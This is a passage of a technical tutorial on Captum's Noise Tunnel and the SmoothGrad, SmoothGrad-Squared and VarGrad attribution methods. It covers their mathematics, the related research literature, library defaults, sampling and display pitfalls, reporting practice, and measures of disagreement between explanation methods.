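Noise Tunnel leaves the base method itself unchanged. It alters the inputs that go in and combines the maps that come out.

### The algorithm in steps

For one image, Captum's source code does the following:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in every copy. Each colour value of each pixel gets its own random draw.
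3. Run the base method on each noisy copy, with the same target class and, unless the user asks for random baselines, the same baseline.
4. For each feature, add up the $n$ attributions, and separately add up their squares.
5. Divide both sums by $n$ to get the mean and the mean square.
6. Return the mean for SmoothGrad, the mean square for SmoothGrad-Squared, or the mean square minus the squared mean for VarGrad.

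If $a_i^{(k)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ on copy $k$, the SmoothGrad score $S_i$, the SmoothGrad-Squared score $Q_i$ and the VarGrad score $V_i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_i^{(k)}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(a_i^{(k)}\big)^2, \qquad V_i = Q_i - S_i^2$$

Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ makes the variance estimate too small on average. With Captum's default of five copies, the average shortfall is a fifth. Dividing by $n$ shrinks every feature's score by the same factor, so the order of the features doesn't change.

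Since the code keeps only running sums, a user who is short of memory can process the copies a few at a time. The computation is still $n$ times that of the base method. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and 50 noisy copies takes 2,500 forward and backward passes for one map. Each run returns only one of the three outputs, so comparing all three takes three runs with fresh noise. Some of the difference between the maps will then come from the random draws.

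The function from the previous section, $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$, has gradient (0, 0.5) at the input (2, 1). Suppose the user makes five copies, and the noise moves $x_1$ to 2.6, 0.7, 1.9, 3.1 and 1.4. Only the second copy has $x_1$ below 1, where the slope in $x_1$ is 1, so the five gradients for $x_1$ are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is always 0.5. The gradients sum to 1 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$, and their squares sum to 1 and 1.25. SmoothGrad returns (0.2, 0.5), SmoothGrad-Squared returns (0.2, 0.25), and VarGrad returns (0.16, 0).

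### What each output discards

Four made-up features, each with its gradient on four noisy copies, show how much the choice matters:

| Gradients on the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

SmoothGrad keeps the sign, so positive and negative values cancel. A feature whose effect keeps changing direction gets 0, the same score as a feature with no effect.

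SmoothGrad-Squared discards the sign of the gradient, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and here it gives all four features the same score. Squaring also exaggerates the ratios between gradients, so a feature with ten times the gradient of another gets a hundred times the score. This makes a heatmap look sparser and more clear-cut without adding any information.

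VarGrad discards both the sign and the average level of the attributions, because it measures only how much they vary between noisy copies. A strong effect that is the same in every copy scores 0, whether it is positive or negative.

The formula for $V_i$ also means that $Q_i = S_i^2 + V_i$. A pixel can therefore be bright in a SmoothGrad-Squared map because its effect is consistently strong or because it varies widely across the noisy copies. Looking at the SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps as well can help distinguish the two cases.

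All this assumes that the base method returns signed values. If it returns absolute values, the gradients 2, −2, 2, −2 become 2, 2, 2, 2 before Noise Tunnel averages them. SmoothGrad then gives 2 instead of 0, and VarGrad gives 0 instead of 4. Taking absolute values after averaging would leave the original results of 0 and 4 unchanged, so a user should check which step takes them.

### The two-feature function under noise

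As the number of copies grows, the scores approach values that are easy to calculate. Noise pushes $x_1$ from 2 to below 1 with probability $p = \Phi(-1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The gradient for $x_1$ is 1 on those copies and 0 on the rest, so its mean is $p$, its mean square is also $p$ (because $1^2 = 1$), and its variance is $p - p^2$.

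| Noise level $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.159, 0.5) | (0.159, 0.25) | (0.133, 0) |
| 2 | (0.309, 0.5) | (0.309, 0.25) | (0.213, 0) |

Compared with (0, 0), $x_1$ contributes 1 to the output and $x_2$ contributes 0.5. Averaging handles the saturation in $x_1$ poorly. Noise raises the score of $x_1$ because some copies reach the part of the function where it still has an effect. But however strong the noise is, fewer than half the copies fall below 1, so the score stays under 0.5 and SmoothGrad never ranks $x_1$ first.

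The SmoothGrad-Squared ranking depends on the noise level. Feature $x_2$ comes first at $\sigma = 1$ and $x_1$ comes first at $\sigma = 2$, with the switch at about $\sigma = 1.48$. The order at $\sigma = 2$ matches the contributions only by luck. If the weight of $x_2$ were 0.8 instead of 0.5, $x_2$ would still contribute less than $x_1$, but its score would be 0.64, which $x_1$ could not reach at any noise level.

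VarGrad gives $x_2$ a score of 0, even though $x_2$ supplies a third of the output, because its effect is constant. The score would still be 0 if its weight were raised from 0.5 to 500.

The scores approach these values as the number of copies grows. With five copies at $\sigma = 1$, there is a 42 percent chance that no copy falls below 1, and then all three methods give $x_1$ a score of exactly 0. With 50 copies, that chance is about 1 in 5,600, and the SmoothGrad score for $x_1$ is typically within about 0.05 of 0.159.

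The results also depend on the base method. With Integrated Gradients, a baseline of (0, 0) and $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad gives (0.917, 0.5), which is close to the true contributions. VarGrad gives (0.068, 0.25), so it now ranks $x_2$, the feature with a constant effect, first. The attribution of $x_2$ on each copy is 0.5 times its noisy value, so it varies with the noise that Noise Tunnel adds to $x_2$. VarGrad therefore partly measures the added noise when the base method is Integrated Gradients or Input times Gradient.

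### The SmoothGrad paper and its evidence

The idea of averaging came from an attempt to explain why plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the derivative of the class score fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input, which would make the gradient at any one point partly arbitrary. This is plausible for ReLU networks because their slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect the slopes to vary smoothly.

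Their direct evidence is a plot for one pixel in one image. They drew one sample of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and gradually added it to the image. At each point they plotted the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values, as a share of the largest derivative in the whole gradient. The last image looked the same as the first, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the three derivatives changed a lot.

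A plot of one pixel can't show how common such fluctuations are. Also, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the plot covers a noise level of only 1 percent, while the paper favours 10 to 20 percent. Averaging at the higher level would cancel fine fluctuations like these, but it would also average over much bigger changes to the image, which the plot doesn't cover.

Most of the tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. One test compared maps for five gazelle photographs at several noise levels, with each map averaged over 50 noisy copies. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values seemed to give the best balance between keeping the map sharp and preserving the structure of the photograph, though the ideal level varied between images. Averaging more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

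They then inspected a random sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad gave consistently more coherent maps than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, with the bright pixels staying on the object. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to fail on images with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and thought that SmoothGrad separated the two objects better than the other methods did. Averaging also improved the look of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps. The most coherent maps came from a network that had also been trained on noisy images.

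Smilkov and colleagues made all of these judgments by eye. They leave open whether the speckle reflects what the network does. If it does, SmoothGrad makes the map prettier by removing true information. They add that the sharpening could have another cause, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

The improvement doesn't always appear. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports that SmoothGrad didn't seem to produce a sharp map at any noise level tried, with either of two networks, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Bacha and George still gave the fluctuation argument as a justification in 2025, with the same description of erratic gradients in ReLU networks.

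### The gradient of a blurred model

Whether the conjecture is right is an empirical matter, but what SmoothGrad computes is not, at least when the base method is the plain gradient with its signs. Define a blurred score as the average of the class score over noisy copies of the input:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

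$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows. The corners of a ReLU network don't invalidate this result, because a random copy almost never lands exactly on one. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same average as a convolution, the operation that blurs a signal. Here the blur is over possible pixel values, not across neighbouring pixels in the picture.

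A SmoothGrad map is therefore the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model in use. In the worked function with $\sigma = 1$, the blurred score at (2, 1) is 1.417, and the real score is 1.5. Raising $x_1$ slightly would raise the blurred score at a rate of 0.159 but leave the real score unchanged. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of a small input change on the real score, whereas SmoothGrad does not.

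The same shift affects completeness. With SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the blurred score minus the baseline's score, which is 0.917 − (−0.5) = 1.417 in the example. Captum can report how far each noisy copy's attributions are from their correct total, but a small error doesn't mean that the final map adds up to the correct total for the original photograph.

The averaging is also less local when the input has many features. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If these are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise level is 0.1, the distance between the image and a typical copy is $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$. Switching about 1,500 of the values from 0 to 1 would give the same distance. Almost no copy is near the original, even if people can't see much difference.

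A simple ripple shows which fluctuations the blur removes. Suppose the gradient for one pixel varies as $\cos(kx)$, where a larger $k$ means a faster ripple. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(k(x + \varepsilon))\big] = e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

Averaging leaves 1 percent of the ripple when $k\sigma = 3$ and 96 percent when $k\sigma = 0.3$. If speckle comes from fast ripples, as Smilkov and colleagues suspect, SmoothGrad will remove it.

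SmoothGrad-Squared does not average out the ripple, because the square of a ripple is never negative and so nothing cancels. Its average tends to 1/2 however fast the ripple is, and so does VarGrad's. Both methods turn rapid fluctuation into a high score, so the original argument for averaging does not apply to them. Support for them has to come from other evidence, such as tests that retrain a model without the highlighted pixels.

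### Does SmoothGrad smooth anything?

An early theoretical paper appears to contradict this account. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the noisy gradient as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. With one feature, and with $M$ for the gradient, their result for SmoothGrad is

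$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x + \varepsilon)\big] \approx M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \cdots$$

The odd-numbered derivatives drop out because positive and negative noise are equally likely. Seo and colleagues found only the plain gradient and its higher derivatives, with no term that represented smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth".

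The formula is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the series as a whole *is* the smoothed gradient. The ripple makes this easy to check. For $M(x) = \cos(kx)$ the second derivative is $-k^2 M$ and the fourth is $k^4 M$, so the series becomes

$$\cos(kx)\left(1 - \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{k^4\sigma^4}{8} - \cdots\right)$$

The bracket is the standard series for $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, the factor by which blurring shrinks the ripple, so the two accounts give the same number. The series also shows that a SmoothGrad score mixes the slope at the input with information about how the slope changes nearby.

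The other claim, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, is more accurate. The first term of the series for VarGrad is $\sigma^2 M'(x)^2$, and $M(x)$ does not appear anywhere in the series. This is why $x_2$ scores 0 whatever its weight. VarGrad still depends on how the gradient changes, so it is independent only of the gradient's value at the input.

The expansion also needs a function with smooth derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. At (2, 1), the gradient for $x_1$ and all higher derivatives are zero, so every term of both series is zero, but the correct values at $\sigma = 1$ are 0.159 and 0.133. These values come entirely from a corner in the function some distance away, which doesn't affect the derivatives at (2, 1). Seo and colleagues answer that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but this doesn't make a ReLU network itself smooth. They also acknowledge that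 computing the series directly is intractable.

### The link to LIME

SmoothGrad can also be described without any gradients. LIME is a popular explanation method that samples inputs near the one of interest, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad on the plain gradient gives the same expected scores as a simplified version called C-LIME, provided both use the same Gaussian noise. For each feature, the shared score is

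$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(x_i + \varepsilon_i,\; f(x + \varepsilon)\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how the feature and the output vary together. Dividing it by the variance of the noise gives the slope of the best-fitting linear model over the neighbourhood. For the worked function, sampling around (2, 1) with $\sigma = 1$ and running an ordinary regression on the outputs would give slopes close to 0.159 and 0.5.

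A SmoothGrad map is probably best read as the overall trend of the score in a region around the input. For $x_1$ the trend is weak because most of the region is flat. The noise level matters so much because it determines how large the region is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choice of neighbourhood among five mathematical choices behind attribution methods, and argue that studies should report such choices along with the map.

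An off-the-shelf LIME map may look quite different from a SmoothGrad map, because standard LIME sorts feature values into discrete categories, gives nearby samples more weight, and favours explanations that use few features. C-LIME, the variant proved equivalent to SmoothGrad, does none of this. The proof doesn't cover SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

Agarwal and colleagues also bounded how much the expected map can change between two nearby inputs. The bound is proportional to the largest gradient divided by $\sigma$, so more noise makes the maps of similar images more alike. This is good only if the maps are informative, since a method that ignored its input would also give similar images similar maps. They showed that halving the error takes about four times as many copies, but that the number needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps explain why a few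 dozen copies can be enough for a large image. In their experiments, on data from areas such as online shopping and finance, SmoothGrad needed far fewer copies than the theory required.

### When smoothing helps

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) still described the reason SmoothGrad reduces noise as unknown, and warned that a smoothed gradient may not represent the original one faithfully. The warning is fair, but the mechanism is better understood than the paper suggests, because averaging cancels any part of the gradient that changes sign quickly as the input varies. It remains unclear how much of the speckle in a real network is of this kind, and how much of it matters to the prediction.

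*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this in terms of frequency, meaning how quickly the model's output varies as a pixel's value changes. Taking a gradient amplifies fast variation, because a fast ripple is steeper than a slow one of the same height. Averaging over noise damps fast variation. A smoothed gradient map therefore favours a middle band of frequencies, and more noise shifts that band towards slower variation. As a result, changing the noise level can reverse the ranking of two pixels that matter equally but at different frequencies.

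The paper proves this swap for SmoothGrad-Squared under what it calls a strong assumption about the network. Its formula also implies that noise removes fast variation from SmoothGrad-Squared. That can't be true in general, because the squared ripple above never averages away. The worked function still shows the swap without relying on the paper's assumption. To avoid depending on a single noise level, the paper suggests averaging SmoothGrad-Squared maps over many levels.

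Another weakness, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that Noise Tunnel doesn't keep the noisy values within the valid range, so about half the copies of a black pixel fall below the minimum value. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20 percent noise and 50 copies of each, they found that 12.6 percent of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every photograph had some. They blame these values for the speckle that remains after averaging.

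AdaptGrad instead sets the noise separately for each pixel, according to how far its value is from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, a mid-grey pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. This makes every copy closer to a possible image. But black and white pixels keep their original values in every copy, so the neighbourhood being sampled depends on the colours in the photograph, and it isn't obvious that this makes the map more faithful.

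If the user only wants a cleaner heatmap, blurring the finished map takes less computation because it needs only one map per image. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares blurring with SmoothGrad on composite images, where attribution should fall in the cell that contains the target class. Blurring Integrated Gradients or Input times Gradient maps put significantly more of the attribution in the right cell than SmoothGrad did, except for Input times Gradient on a ResNet-18 network. However, blurring lets some attribution leak into neighbouring cells.

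The clearest evidence that noise helps is that separately trained networks then agree more on which pixels score highest. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. They took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map and measured overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. For the plain gradient, the overlap was 0.061. With 15 percent noise and 100 copies, it doubled to 0.122, or from roughly 60 shared pixels out of 500 to 110. For Integrated Gradients, it rose from 0.085 to 0.163. Noise also increased the overlap between networks with different architectures, although a separate measure of visual similarity did not always improve.

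More noise made the maps more stable but also moved them further from the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on this distance that is proportional to the noise level. They call the distance a loss of "fidelity", but they mean only fidelity to the unsmoothed map, so it doesn't show which map better reflects the model's reasoning.

Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of noise depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a misclassification wants to understand one particular network, including its quirks, and should use little or no noise. A researcher who wants to learn about the world, such as which part of a retinal scan relates to anaemia, needs a pattern that would reappear if the network were retrained on new data, and so has more reason to smooth. Even then, an overlap of 110 pixels in 500 means that most of the highlighted pixels are specific to one network.

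## Setting the noise, the samples and the display

Two people can run SmoothGrad on the same model and input and get different maps because their libraries have different defaults. In the two-feature function at (2, 1), $x_1$ scores 0.159 on average at a noise level of 1.0, the default in Captum. The documentation page *VarGrad* lists a default of 0.2 for Xplique, a similar library for TensorFlow. At that level, only about 3 noisy copies in 10 million reach the part of the function where $x_1$ has an effect, so $x_1$ scores 0.

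### The defaults

The table compares the defaults of three libraries with the original advice from Smilkov and colleagues. Xplique follows this advice fairly closely. MONAI, a medical imaging library, uses half as many copies.

| Source | Copies | Noise | Unit of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | About 50 | 10 to 20% | Share of the input range |
| Captum | 5 | 1.0 | The input's own units |
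| Xplique | 50 | 0.2 | The input's own units |
| MONAI | 25 | 0.15 | Share of the range found in this input |

The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, also defaults to 25 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.15. In tf-keras-vis' *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, the default is 0 noisy copies, so a user who changes nothing gets a plain gradient map.

Captum's defaults are best treated as placeholders. Its introductory example uses 4 copies and a noise level of 0.02, a fiftieth of the default. But other software can apply the defaults without users ever seeing them. For example, FoXAI, a tool built on Captum, wraps Integrated Gradients in Noise Tunnel with 5 copies and a noise level of 1.0 unless the user changes them.

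Old code and tutorials may set the number of copies with `n_samples`, the name given in Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, an older documentation page. The argument is now `nt_samples`, as in version 0.9.0 of Kokhlikyan and colleagues' library, released in April 2026. Noise Tunnel passes any argument it doesn't recognise to the base method, so `n_samples=50` causes an error with the plain gradient. GradientSHAP has its own `n_samples` argument, so it accepts the 50, and Noise Tunnel runs with 5 copies and no error.

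### Converting the noise to the input's scale

To use noise of a given share of the range, multiply the share by the range:

$$\sigma = \text{share} \times (x_{\max} - x_{\min})$$

Many networks trained on ImageNet take normalised pixels as input. The usual procedure scales each colour channel to the range 0 to 1, subtracts a mean, and divides by 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. The red channel then spans 1/0.229 ≈ 4.4 units, and the other two span slightly more. A noise level of 1.0 is about 23 percent of the red channel's range, a little above the recommended band.

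| Pixel scale | Range | Noise of 1.0 | Noise of 0.2 | Setting for 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet normalisation | About 4.4 | 23% | 4.5% | 0.66 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 0.4% | 0.08% | 38 |

The same default can therefore nearly destroy an image or leave it almost untouched. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 1.0 pushes a mid-grey pixel outside the valid range in about 62 percent of copies. If they run from 0 to 255, the map will look much like the plain gradient, and the user may wrongly conclude that smoothing doesn't help.

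A percentage is also ambiguous without the range it refers to. MONAI measures the range of each input separately. On a 0 to 1 scale, 15% noise is therefore 0.15 for a photograph with full contrast, but 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 for one whose values run from 0.3 to 0.7. Scaling the noise to the contrast is reasonable, but it lets a single extreme value, such as one from a metal implant in a scan, raise the noise for every pixel. A fixed range makes maps easier to compare across images.

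Captum accepts a separate noise level for each input tensor (an array of numbers passed to the model), but not for each feature within a tensor. This hardly matters for the three colour channels of an image, but in a table that holds age in years and income in dollars, noise of 1.0 is substantial for age and negligible for income. The user can standardise the columns first or pass them as separate tensors.

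### Sampling error and when to stop

A map made from $n$ copies estimates the map that infinitely many copies would give. If a feature's attribution has standard deviation $s$ across the copies, the typical error of its mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The error with five copies is therefore $\sqrt{50/5} \approx 3.2$ times the error with 50. In the two-feature function with $\sigma = 1$, the typical error for $x_1$ with five copies is 0.163, which is larger than the score being estimated, 0.159.

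VarGrad needs more noisy copies of the input, because variances are hard to estimate from small samples. If the attributions follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71 percent of the true variance with 5 copies and 20 percent with 50.

Fifty copies may not be the right number for every model, but a user can check directly:

1. Make two maps of the same input with $n$ copies each, using different random seeds.
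2. Compute the rank correlation between them, after any step that drops signs or combines colour channels.
3. If it is at least 0.95, average the two maps and stop. Otherwise, double $n$ and repeat.

The threshold of 0.95 is a judgment, and a lower one may be enough for a rough look at an image. If the conclusion depends on a short list of each map's top pixels, the overlap between the two lists is a better check, because the correlation across the whole map can be high even when the top pixels change.

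One pair of runs also gives an estimate of how many copies the user will need. If two runs have correlation $r$, runs with $k$ times as many copies should have a correlation of about

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how lengthening a test will improve its reliability. It was derived for ordinary correlation, so it is only a guide for rank correlation. If two runs of 5 copies correlate at 0.5, two runs of 50 should reach about 0.91, and reaching 0.95 would take about 95 copies. Agreement between runs shows only that there are enough copies, because two runs with a badly chosen noise level can also agree almost perfectly.

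### The random seed

The seed determines which random noise the computer generates. With only a few copies, someone could try several seeds and publish the best-looking map, so it is good practice to fix the seed in advance and record it. Captum's introductory example sets the seeds of PyTorch and NumPy, Python's standard numerical library.

Resetting the seed before each run also lets SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same noisy copies, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

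The same seed may not reproduce a map exactly. Noise Tunnel draws the noise for a whole batch of images at once, so an image can get different noise if other images come before it in the batch. According to a comment in Captum's source code, the function that draws the noise also seems very difficult to make deterministic. Saving the map's raw scores along with the seed avoids the need for an exact rerun.

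### What it costs

Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and 50 noisy copies takes 2,500 gradient evaluations per image, and comparing two independent runs doubles that to 5,000. On a machine that computes 500 gradients per second, the two runs take 10 seconds for one image and nearly three hours for 1,000 images. Finding a suitable number of copies on a few dozen images and then using it for the rest takes less time.

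Cutting the number of steps saves time too, but the attributions may not add up to the correct total. Captum's introductory example averages the errors of the noisy copies for each input. Errors of 0.3 and −0.3 would cancel out, so it is better to take absolute values before averaging.

By default, Noise Tunnel processes all copies together. If memory runs out, setting `nt_samples_batch_size` to 5, for example, makes it process 50 copies in ten groups.

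### Absolute values before or after averaging

The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters, because gradients of +1 and −1 average to 0 but their absolute values average to 1. The published SmoothGrad formula averages signed gradients, and Smilkov and colleagues discuss absolute values only as a way to display the result.

Captum's plain gradient method, Saliency, returns absolute gradients by default (`abs=True`), so wrapping it in Noise Tunnel takes absolute values before averaging and does not reproduce the published method. Passing `abs=False` when running Noise Tunnel fixes this, because Noise Tunnel forwards the argument to Saliency. The user can still take absolute values of the finished map.

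Taking absolute values before averaging rather than after makes a large difference for the pixels that SmoothGrad is meant to clean up. If a pixel's gradient varies across the noisy copies in a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, taking absolute values first gives it a score of about 0.80, however many copies there are. Taking them last gives it a typical score that shrinks as copies are added and is only about 0.11 with 50 copies.

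Taking absolute values before averaging, rather than after, can also change which pixel ranks higher. Suppose pixel A's gradient has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while pixel B's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With enough copies, averaging the signed gradients gives A 0.5 and B 0. Averaging their absolute values gives A about 0.90 and B about 1.60, so B ranks higher even though it has no consistent effect. The order doesn't affect SmoothGrad-Squared.

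Other libraries need the same check. MONAI's class called SmoothGrad has a setting named `magnitude`, which is on by default. It adds up the squared gradients, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2}$$

With `magnitude` on, which is the default, this ranks the features exactly as SmoothGrad-Squared does, despite the name. The scores also shrink as noisy copies are added, and going from 25 to 100 copies roughly halves them. Turning `magnitude` off gives the signed mean. PAIR's library has a setting with the same name, also on by default, and tf-keras-vis takes absolute gradients by default.

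### Display choices

Converting the scores to colours can change what a reader sees as much as the noise level does. A colour image has three scores per pixel, so the display has to combine them. Suppose they are 3 for red, −2 for green and −1 for blue. Captum's plotting function adds them before taking the absolute value, so the pixel gets 0 and disappears. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, which gives 3. PAIR's greyscale display adds the absolute values, which gives 6.

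Whether to show signs depends on the method and the data. Smilkov and colleagues found that signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. The case for keeping signs is stronger with Integrated Gradients, where a negative score means the feature lowered the output compared with the baseline. By default, Captum shows absolute values in shades of blue, so evidence for and against a class appears in the same colour.

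A colour scale for signed scores needs zero in the middle. If scores run from −1 to 4 and the software stretches them across a blue-white-red scale, zero falls a fifth of the way along, and pixels with no effect look blue. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of another attribution library, Zennit, warns that setting the minimum to zero on a symmetric scale cuts off every negative score.

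A few extreme scores can also leave the rest of a map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues avoid this by capping scores at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1 percent of pixels the brightest colour. Captum's `outlier_perc=2` setting looks similar, but it is based on the share of total attribution instead of the share of pixels. In a map of 1,000 pixels, suppose 995 score evenly between 0 and 1 and five score 100. A 99th percentile cap puts full brightness at about 0.99, so the ordinary pixels use the whole colour range. The five outliers hold about half of the total attribution, so Captum's cap stays at 100 and every other pixel gets at most 1 percent of full brightness. To get the percentile version in Captum, the user can cap the scores before plotting and set `outlier_perc` to 0.

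Captum also scales each map separately. A map whose largest score is 0.001 can look as bright as one whose largest score is 10, so users can't compare brightness between images unless they set a common scale.

Whatever the base method, the display step can reintroduce the problems of multiplying a map by the image. Captum's `masked_image` option multiplies the photograph by the scaled scores, so a black pixel stays black even if it has the highest score in the map. Showing the heatmap beside the photograph avoids this.

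### Inputs that cannot take noise

Gaussian noise makes sense only when a slightly different value is still a meaningful input. Language models receive text as token numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. Adding 0.3 to token number 2,041 doesn't give a slightly different word, and even token 2,042 may be unrelated to it. Categories have the same problem, since a blood group coded as 3 can't become 3.2.

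For text, users usually add noise to the vectors that the network looks up for each token. In Captum, this means splitting the model in two, so that the vectors are the input to the part being explained. Wrapping Noise Tunnel around one of Captum's layer methods won't work, because Noise Tunnel still adds the noise to the model's original input. With Integrated Gradients, the user can add up the scores within each vector to get one score per token. The advice to use 10 to 20 percent noise came from images and doesn't carry over, since token vectors have no fixed range like the one from black to white. A user should try several noise levels and check whether the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

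When a model takes a mixture of inputs, Captum offers two ways to keep some of them free of noise:

- **A noise level of 0.0 for that tensor.** The tensor still gets attributions. This suits categories coded as decimal zeros and ones, but not token numbers. Even zero noise turns whole numbers into decimals, which the layer that looks up the vectors won't accept.
- **Passing the input through `additional_forward_args`.** The model receives it unchanged, but it gets no attributions.

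Replacing a category with other real categories and recording the change in the class score is often a more informative measure of how much that category matters than any gradient.

### What to report

Settings can differ even within a paper. Bacha and George used 50 copies and noise of 10 percent of the normalised pixel range for one set of maps, then 30 copies and 5 percent in a later experiment. They stated both, which is what a reader needs. To make a map reproducible, a report should give the following for each experiment:

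- the model and its weights, and whether it was in evaluation mode, which turns off random training features such as dropout
- the library and its version
- the size of the input and any rescaling or normalisation
- the output explained, including the class and whether it was a score or a probability
- the base method and its own settings, such as the baseline and the number of steps
- the way the copies were combined, and whether absolute values came before or after averaging
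- the noise level in input units, the range behind any percentage, and any inputs left without noise
- the number of copies and the correlation between two independent runs
- the random seed and the batch size
- the display settings: how the colour channels were combined, whether signs were kept, the cap, the colour scale, and any multiplication by the image

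## Measuring how far the maps disagree, and how practitioners respond

Recording every setting makes a map reproducible, but two reproducible maps of the same prediction can still conflict, and a user needs a measure of agreement to say how badly. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues built six such measures from interviews with data scientists and applied them to six explanation methods. They ran a second study of how people choose when explanations conflict.

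### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance for 30 minutes each. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often saw the methods disagree. The team recruited them through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so these rates probably overstate how often data scientists in general see such disagreements.

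Twenty-one participants called the set of top features the most critical information they used, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Nineteen checked whether each top feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 looked closely at the features' order. Sixteen compared particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision. One participant described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

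Twenty-four of the 25 practitioners thought that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, since LIME returns the slopes of a linear model while SHAP values divide a probability among the features. All six measures therefore use only the order of the features and their signs.

### The six measures

Four of the measures look at the top $k$ features of each map, by size of attribution regardless of sign. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the two sets of top features, and let $R_a(i)$ and $R_b(i)$ be the ranks of feature $i$. Then

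$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : R_a(i) = R_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement drops the rank condition and instead requires the feature to have the same sign in both maps. Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

The other two measures cover any set of features the user selects, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ features without ties is

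$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that the two maps put in the same order.

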